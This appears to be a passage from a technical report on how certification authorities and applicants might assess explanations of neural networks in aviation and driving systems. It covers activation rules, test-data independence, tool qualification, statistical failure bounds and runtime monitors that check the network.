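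The system's design provides another kind of explanation. The network outputs six numbers that describe the runway's geometry in the picture, such as where its edges would meet, and ordinary software calculates the position from them. Engineers can draw this geometry over the camera picture. If the lines fit the runway, the calculated position will be accurate enough, regardless of how the network produced the numbers. This could also work for taxiing, because an estimated distance and heading determine where the centreline should appear to a camera whose mounting is known. Someone or something still has to check the drawing, so this helps more in development and accident investigation than in an aircraft without a pilot.

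Balduzzi and colleagues also compare the DO-178C objectives with what learning assurance would add. Their list of additional outputs includes datasets, design documents and performance reports, but no explanations. They propose a Plan for Learning Aspects of Certification, in which the applicant sets out how it will meet the objectives, including those on explainability. An applicant could use this plan to agree with the authority on the purpose of the activation rules before collecting evidence.

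### Is the test data independent?

An assessor should first ask which pictures the applicant used to train the network, to find the rules and to test the rules. Splitting video frames at random isn't enough, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. According to Brat, NASA cut each video into blocks, assigned whole blocks to training or testing, and discarded the edges of the test blocks. It makes sense to split the pictures used to find and test the rules in the same way.

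Blocks from the same runway still share its markings and surroundings. In an interim evaluation of the landing network, the median error in locating the runway threshold was 1.6 pixels on real training pictures and 17.3 pixels on runways excluded from training. Rules could also perform worse on new runways, so at least some of the test pictures should come from airports that were not used to find the rules.

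Developers can also make a test set unsuitable for final evaluation by examining it during development. Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed the failures on their test pictures, corrected the training data and trained again until the network reached the required precision. This is a good way to improve a network, but the final score no longer comes from unseen data. Paul and colleagues would prevent this by keeping the data for development and for qualification completely separate. Balduzzi and colleagues propose leaving the test pictures unlabelled until they are needed. They acknowledge that they didn't collect such a test set for their own project and used validation pictures instead.

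Choosing the best of many rules can also make them look more precise than they are. Suppose an applicant has 400 rules that are each right 70% of the time, and tests each on ten pictures. About 11 of them will get all ten right by luck. If the applicant submits only those 11, the file will show perfect precision. The assessor should therefore ask how many rules the applicant tested, and require the selected ones to be retested on new pictures.

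### Does the rule hold on the aircraft's computer?

Dmitriev and colleagues tested their network only on a PC. Balduzzi and colleagues converted theirs with a compiler and flew it on development hardware with a graphics processor, not on hardware built for certification. They say engineers should rerun the development datasets after installing the network on the operational hardware. Paul and colleagues likewise call for two rounds of verification, one on the finished model and one on the target computer or a suitable substitute.

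Rounding can change which pictures an activation rule covers while hardly changing the network's output, so comparing outputs isn't enough. This affects on/off rules too. If engineers store activations between 0 and 10 in 256 steps to save computing time, an activation of 0.01 becomes zero, and the neuron goes from "on" to "off". The applicant should run the same pictures through the network before and after rounding, count how many each rule starts or stops covering, and measure the rule's precision again.

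A monitor also needs access to the activations, but a compiler may merge layers or overwrite their values to save memory. If so, engineers have to make the monitored layer an extra output, and they should do this before the final verification because it changes the program.

### Does the extraction tool need qualification?

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Qualification is strictest for tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, because a fault in the tool could introduce an error into that software. It is less strict for tools that could only fail to detect an error. The qualification required for activation rules therefore depends on which program the applicant relies on.

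The program that grows the decision tree only produces candidate rules. A second program can read the recorded activations, check each rule's conditions and count how often the output property holds. If the applicant relies only on that count, there is a good case for qualifying only the small counting program. Balduzzi and colleagues similarly argue that the training software matters less if engineers evaluate the finished network on the operational computer.

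Solvers are harder to check, because running the network can confirm a counterexample but not a proof. The applicant would have to qualify the solver, confirm its result with a second, independent solver, or use one that writes out its proof for a simpler program to check. If another program turns rules into code for an onboard monitor, that code will run in flight, so the applicant has to verify it fully or qualify the program that generated it to the strictest standard.

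Checking every reported rule doesn't reveal the rules the tool missed. If an unqualified tool finds no rules for systematic failures, an applicant therefore can't use that result to argue that the network has none.

In objective LM-03 of its 2021 draft, EASA also asked applicants to state what credit they sought from the training environment and to qualify the environment accordingly. Brat's summary doesn't match any NASA tool to this objective.

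### What has to be redone after retraining?

Retraining invalidates the rules, proofs, monitor, heat maps and any names given to neurons. The labelled pictures can stay only if the developers haven't used the test results to decide how to retrain. Otherwise they need new ones, which are expensive. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that recording a million pictures at six a second would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them. An applicant that expects to retrain several times should record more pictures than it needs at first and keep some of them unlabelled.

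An assessor can easily check whether the evidence belongs to the current weights. The file should give the same identification number for the network, the rules, the test results and the monitor, and no result should be older than the weights.

### How much of the operating domain do the rules cover?

A single coverage figure can be misleading. Suppose a set of rules covers 7,400 of 10,000 test pictures, or 74%. If 8,000 are bright and 2,000 are dark, the rules might cover 90% of the bright pictures and 10% of the dark ones. The applicant would have almost no explanation of the network's behavior on night flights.

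To count coverage by condition, the applicant needs a precise list of conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for producing one. The method starts with how people will use the system and where it will operate, breaks the system down into functions, and then defines the ODD of the learned component, including the range and distribution of each operating parameter. An applicant could put these parameters in a table and add columns for the share of pictures that the rules cover and the rules' precision.

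Werner and colleagues tried the method on a collision-avoidance system. For a camera system, someone would also have to label each picture with its conditions, such as the sun's height. The framework serves seven of EASA's objectives, none of which is about explainability. Werner and colleagues say it isn't sufficient for a complete assurance case.

Even a complete list of conditions doesn't show that the pictures represent them well. EASA wanted MLEAP to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance, and one of MLEAP's three topics was how well data represent real operation. Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the tools they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and experts had to analyze all the results.

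Generalisation bounds are mathematical limits on how much worse a network may do on new data than on test data. In tests, these bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. An applicant therefore can't use such a bound to show that a deep image network's good results on test pictures will carry over to new ones.

The assessor should also ask what the system does with pictures that no rule covers. Brat planned to study whether Prophecy's patterns could measure how much of a network's behaviour the evidence covers. Under the draft guidance, insufficient coverage could lead to an extra layer of protection. A taxiing aircraft, for example, might use the network's estimate only when a rule applies or another sensor's reading agrees with the estimate.

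### Whether any approval has relied on such evidence

None of these projects, and none of the road-vehicle work discussed earlier, reports an approval that relied on activation-based explanations. Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. Authorities can approve individual designs through special conditions or issue papers, but much of the evidence for these approvals is confidential, as are car makers' files, so an approval based on such explanations could exist without the public knowing. An applicant shouldn't count on a precedent and should ask the authority early what credit, if any, it would give for the rules.

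## What industry says, and how much weight explanation should carry

There is no public precedent, so an applicant or assessor can look at what manufacturers have said about explanation. Aviation companies mostly rely on data, tests and system design, and use explanation to look for faults. Some developers of driving software give explanation a larger role, because their newest models can generate explanations in words.

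### Daedalean's changing emphasis

Daedalean, the Swiss company behind the landing system tested with the FAA, initially claimed that it had tools to examine what goes on inside a network and could therefore make "predictable and testable statements" about the network's behaviour in critical situations (founder Luuk van Dijk, quoted in Head, 2019, *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot*). An activation rule is a statement of this kind, though van Dijk didn't name the tools.

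The company's second joint project with EASA, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021, gave explanation a different role. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) argue that learning assurance itself explains the whole system. A pilot can judge whether the data represent the task, and a machine-learning specialist can follow the statistical argument from test results to performance on new pictures. They consider this a stronger explanation than anyone can give for complex human decisions.

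This stretches the meaning of "explanation". The process explains why engineers expect the network to work, but not what the network responds to. The same process could produce a network that follows the painted line or one that follows the edge of the grass, and the "explanation" would be the same for both.

Cima and colleagues use the other methods, such as heat maps, to test whether a network relies on the wrong features. Engineers start by suspecting that the network uses its data in a way that doesn't fit the operating conditions, then collect evidence against that suspicion. In one example, an aircraft detector reported a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training pictures showed R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a triangular part shaped much like a cone. The detector may rely on that part to identify helicopters. Engineers could test this by retouching that part of the pictures.

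By 2025, Daedalean's public case was about data. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), chief executive Bas Gouverneur described collecting a large amount of good data, verifying the trained algorithm on a separate dataset and then locking the algorithm. He didn't mention explanation, but the magazine edited the interview for length, so this is weak evidence that the company had lost interest in explanation.

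In its roadmap, Daedalean planned to obtain level C approvals for traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023, but in August 2025 Gouverneur was still aiming for a first certification by the end of that year. Destinus (2026), which develops flight technology for civil and military use, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026.

### Collins Aerospace, Boeing and Airbus

Collins Aerospace, which makes avionics, has concentrated on proofs. Its ForMuLA project with EASA, completed in April 2023, applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate. According to EASA, the project showed that formal methods can help check a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

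*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains these terms for Collins. A network is stable if a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output. Robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the ODD. The project also checked monotonicity, meaning that the output moves in only one direction as an input increases. For example, a bearing's estimated life shouldn't go up when measured vibration increases and nothing else changes. A proof of monotonicity would also be a useful explanation, because it would describe the effect of an input over a whole range.

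EASA concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. For example, a Collins method presented by MathWorks divides the input space into regions and tries to prove for each one that the network's error stays below a limit. With ten steps per input, five inputs give 100,000 regions, and even the tiny taxiing network, whose inputs are 128 grey values, would have 10¹²⁸.

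Activation rules appear in Collins' plans. Cofer lists eight techniques in a "toolbox for trustworthy ML", one of which extracts patterns of neuron decisions that imply desirable output properties. He doesn't present activation rules as a replacement for trace links, because he considers traceability objectives irrelevant for machine learning.

Collins also used the solver Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The engineers confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. They discovered this unintended behaviour without knowing what any neuron meant.

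Boeing has mostly contributed networks, pictures and requirements to research by others. Vidal Franco, of Boeing Spain, and Neophytides (2026) write more generally in *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* that technical performance is not enough. They list explainability as one of many other requirements, along with traceability, uncertainty estimates, representative data, human oversight and a deterministic fallback. The guidelines come from a European research project and have one Boeing author, so they aren't necessarily company policy.

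Airbus' position is harder to determine. Its subsidiary Airbus Protect belonged to the MLEAP consortium. According to EASA, the project's three main topics were representative data, generalisation and robustness. Explanation was not one of them. However, a research project for an authority is weak evidence of what Airbus would put in its own certification file.

### Driving models that write down their reasons

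Some developers of driving software now offer explanations in plain language. In 2023, the British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, a model that comments on a drive and answers questions about it. LINGO-1 didn't control the car, so its comments described another system's driving. LINGO-2, introduced in 2024, produces both the words and the driving path. In 2025, Nvidia's researchers described Alpamayo-R1, which writes a short chain of causes and plans a path. In January 2026, Nvidia promoted its Alpamayo models as able to explain their driving decisions.

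An assessor could understand "slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross" without any training in machine learning, but the sentence may not give the real reason for the braking. The model could brake because of the brake lights ahead and mention the pedestrian because people usually do so in similar scenes. Nvidia's researchers trained their model to make its words and its path agree, but agreement doesn't show that the stated reason is the real one, because the words and the path could both follow from the same hidden cause.

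Waymo reported in 2024 that its research model EMMA planned better paths when it first described important objects and its intended manoeuvre. Writing the text therefore affects the driving, but it could help by giving the model more computation or better training, even if some of the stated reasons are wrong.

Engineers can test the link between a car's written reason and its path in two ways. They can replace the reason with, say, "the road is clear" and see whether the path changes. They can also remove the pedestrian mentioned in the reason from the picture and see whether both the words and the path change. Suppose the words match the path in 95% of scenes, but replacing the words changes the path in only 10% of them. The words would then describe the car's behavior accurately but would be a poor account of why it behaves that way. An applicant who presents written reasoning as an explanation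 should report both figures.

This is the same problem as with a neuron that detects a shadow but does not affect the steering. It may be harder to notice in a fluent sentence than in a list of thresholds.

### The argument for looking inside

People who want assessors to look inside networks point to faults that more tests of the same kind would never reveal. Cima and colleagues describe a small classifier that used the snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. A heat map for one misclassified husky highlighted the snow.

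The usual reply is that the data were at fault. Cima and colleagues make this point about a well-known story, which they call folklore, of a tank detector that learned to recognise the time of day. The data broke a simple requirement that pictures with and without tanks be spread evenly over the day. If the developers had met it, a detector that relied on the time of day would have failed ordinary testing. TaxiNet partly supports this reply, because simulated runs exposed its afternoon failures without anyone examining its neurons.

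But this works only for conditions that someone thought to list. A developer might vary the time of day, weather and runway and still not notice that every helicopter in the pictures carries the same brand logo. A heat map, or a synthetic picture that strongly activates the "helicopter" output, could reveal the logo even if no one suspected it. Rules for named features can't do this, because someone has to name the feature first.

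Looking inside a network is most valuable for finding more conditions to test. It can't replace the tests, because a network's dependence on a logo may affect one picture in ten or one in a million, and an assessor can't tell which from a heat map.

### Can activation rules mislead as heat maps do?

Heat maps have a problem of their own: some look convincing but reveal nothing about the network. Cima and colleagues summarise three checks that Adebayo and colleagues used in 2018:

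- Replace the trained weights with random ones. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned.
- Train a network on scrambled labels. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on the relation between pictures and labels.
- Compare the map with the output of a simple edge detector. If they look alike, the map may show only the outlines in the picture.

Guided backpropagation, a popular method, failed. A simpler gradient-based method passed, as did Grad-CAM, which is closely related to the method Kadron and colleagues used for TaxiNet. However, passing shows only that a map responds to changes in the network or its training, not that an engineer has interpreted it correctly. Cima and colleagues also cite Rudin's objection that such maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking". In Rudin's example, the maps of a husky picture for the answers "husky"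 and "flute" look much alike.

This criticism applies only partly to activation rules. Another team can test a rule such as "if these five neurons are off, the distance estimate is within a metre of the truth" by counting how often it holds on new pictures. If someone replaced the network's weights with random ones, the estimates would become useless and the rule would almost certainly fail.

Rules for named features are more vulnerable. Even neurons with random weights may respond when a shadow darkens part of the picture, so a decision tree could find thresholds that detect the shadow from the activations of a network that has learned nothing. An applicant can check this by extracting rules from an untrained copy of the network. If the rule for "shadow present" has a precision of 95% in the trained network and 93% in the untrained one, the rule mainly shows that the picture contains a shadow.

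Scrambled labels are less of a danger. A decision tree can fit them perfectly, but testing on held-out pictures would show that the resulting rules fail on new data, provided those pictures are independent of the training set.

The meaning people give to a rule has no such protection. Cima and colleagues warn that papers on synthetic pictures usually show the examples that are easiest to interpret. An applicant could do the same with rules by presenting only those whose heat maps look sensible. An assessor should therefore pick the rules to interpret at random, or at least ask how the applicant picked them.

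### Bounding the failure rate from outside

Other researchers would measure how often the network fails without examining its internals. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that an authority first set two limits: δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of disturbances the system must tolerate. A developer would then use two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system's failure probability does not exceed δ.

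RoMA works in four steps:

1. It takes a picture that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies within ε.
2. For each copy, it records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong class.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and transforms them if they don't.
4. It uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong class's score would cross a set threshold.

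gRoMA repeats this for many pictures of a class, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ.

One advantage of the proposal is that the authority has to state publicly what failure rate it will accept. Anyone with access to the system can also repeat the test without seeing the weights. After retraining, the developer runs the same procedure again, whereas activation rules would need to be extracted again. For small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method.

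The numbers become much less favourable for very rare failures. Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. They calculate the sampling margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which for *n* independent pictures and a confidence of 1 − α gives

margin = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

With 10,000 pictures and 99% confidence, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 10⁻⁹ would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, and testing them at a billion a second would take more than 70 years. Other statistical methods need far fewer, but even with no failures, they would require about 4.6 billion independent pictures.

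The bell curve doesn't solve this, because a check on 1,000 samples can't establish that the curve is still accurate at a probability of 10⁻⁹. That probability corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the average, but the most extreme of 1,000 samples is usually only a little over three away.

The limit is also stated per hour, while RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed picture. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, and one bad picture doesn't necessarily cause a braking failure, so comparing the two figures would require a model of how errors add up over time. The procedure also starts only from pictures that the network classifies correctly, so if a network misses one pedestrian in twenty on undisturbed pictures, those misses don't count towards the result.

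Levy and Perl call the braking example a proof of concept and acknowledge a full validation would need a real deployed system. They also exclude explainability and inputs outside the tested conditions from the certificate. The certificate therefore couldn't be used to tell the network that follows the painted line from the one that follows the grass, unless the disturbances happened to move the grass.

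The approach is more practical for modest claims. About 2.3 million independent pictures would reduce the margin to 0.1 percentage points. This could support a claim that a network rarely fails under specified disturbances, while other parts of the system cover the remaining risk.

After deployment, operators can count real failures instead. Waymo publishes comparisons between its vehicles' crash rates and those of human drivers. These figures don't depend on a choice of ε, but they come too late for a first approval and combine results from different software versions.

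### Limiting what the network can do

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They agree with the advocates of explanation that testing is not enough, because engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties it needs. But they don't expect to learn this about a neural network. They would treat the network as an untrusted black box and have other components check it during operation. Engineers would then have to understand and explain the whole system rather than the network inside it.

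*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a set of notes published in 2020, similarly includes diversity and defence in depth as ways to reduce the trust needed in particular learned components.

Collins used this approach in a collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer describes. A neural network and a backup planner each proposed a manoeuvre. A monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the proposals and selected one. The engineers also tested the system with a deliberately defective network. The monitor doesn't need an explanation of the network's choice, because it can calculate where the manoeuvre would lead.

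Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a comparable check for cars in 2017. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model uses formulas that anyone can read. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2c

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, *b* is the braking it must then achieve, and *c* is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of one second, and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for *a*, *b* and *c*, the minimum distance is 56.5 metres.

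An assessor can check every term in this formula. But if the camera network reports a gap of 60 metres when the real gap is 40, the formula will use the wrong figure. The formula limits the damage from bad planning, but errors in perception need a separate safeguard.

Perception is the main difficulty for the approach. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard for perception may need AI too, and they want it to differ from the main network. The benefit depends heavily on how different the two are. Suppose a network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and its guard misses one failure in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, the combination fails once in a million hours. If one-tenth of the network's failures have causes that also make the guard miss them, the combination fails about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

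*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that practitioners have relatively little guidance on designing an architecture around untrusted components, such as learned ones, so a diagram that shows a guard is not enough evidence of safety.

Explanation could help engineers check whether the network and its guard are likely to fail together. They could blur the same parts of a picture for both and compare which changes make each one fail. If both depend on the same stretch of painted line, worn paint could make both fail at once. Engineers could also use failure rules to collect pictures on which the main network does badly, then count how often the guard fails on them too. That count would support or undermine a specific claim in the safety case, even if nobody could identify the neurons involved.

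### How much weight to give it

How much weight explanation should carry depends on how critical and how complex the network is. Cofer would treat a low-criticality network as a black box and test it against its requirements, with some additional information about its operational design domain (ODD), data and basic structure. An explanation of its neurons would be optional. For small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, he thinks even level A certification is possible, using proofs or extremely dense testing to rule out unintended behaviour. An activation rule would add little to a proof that covers all inputs.

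Explanation matters most for image networks in critical functions. Cofer said in 2023 that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives for such functions. An explanation can expose faults in these networks that proofs, tests and guards miss, but it can't provide the missing failure rate. If an authority let a persuasive explanation make up for too few tests, it would be accepting weaker evidence than the tests would have provided.

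An authority can also reasonably give more weight to an explanation that counts against a network than to one in its favour. If engineers move the edge of the grass in a simulator and the network's distance estimate changes with it, that one experiment is enough reason to require a new network or a restricted operational design domain. A hundred images in which the network responds to the centreline don't rule out the possibility that it will respond to the grass in the next one.
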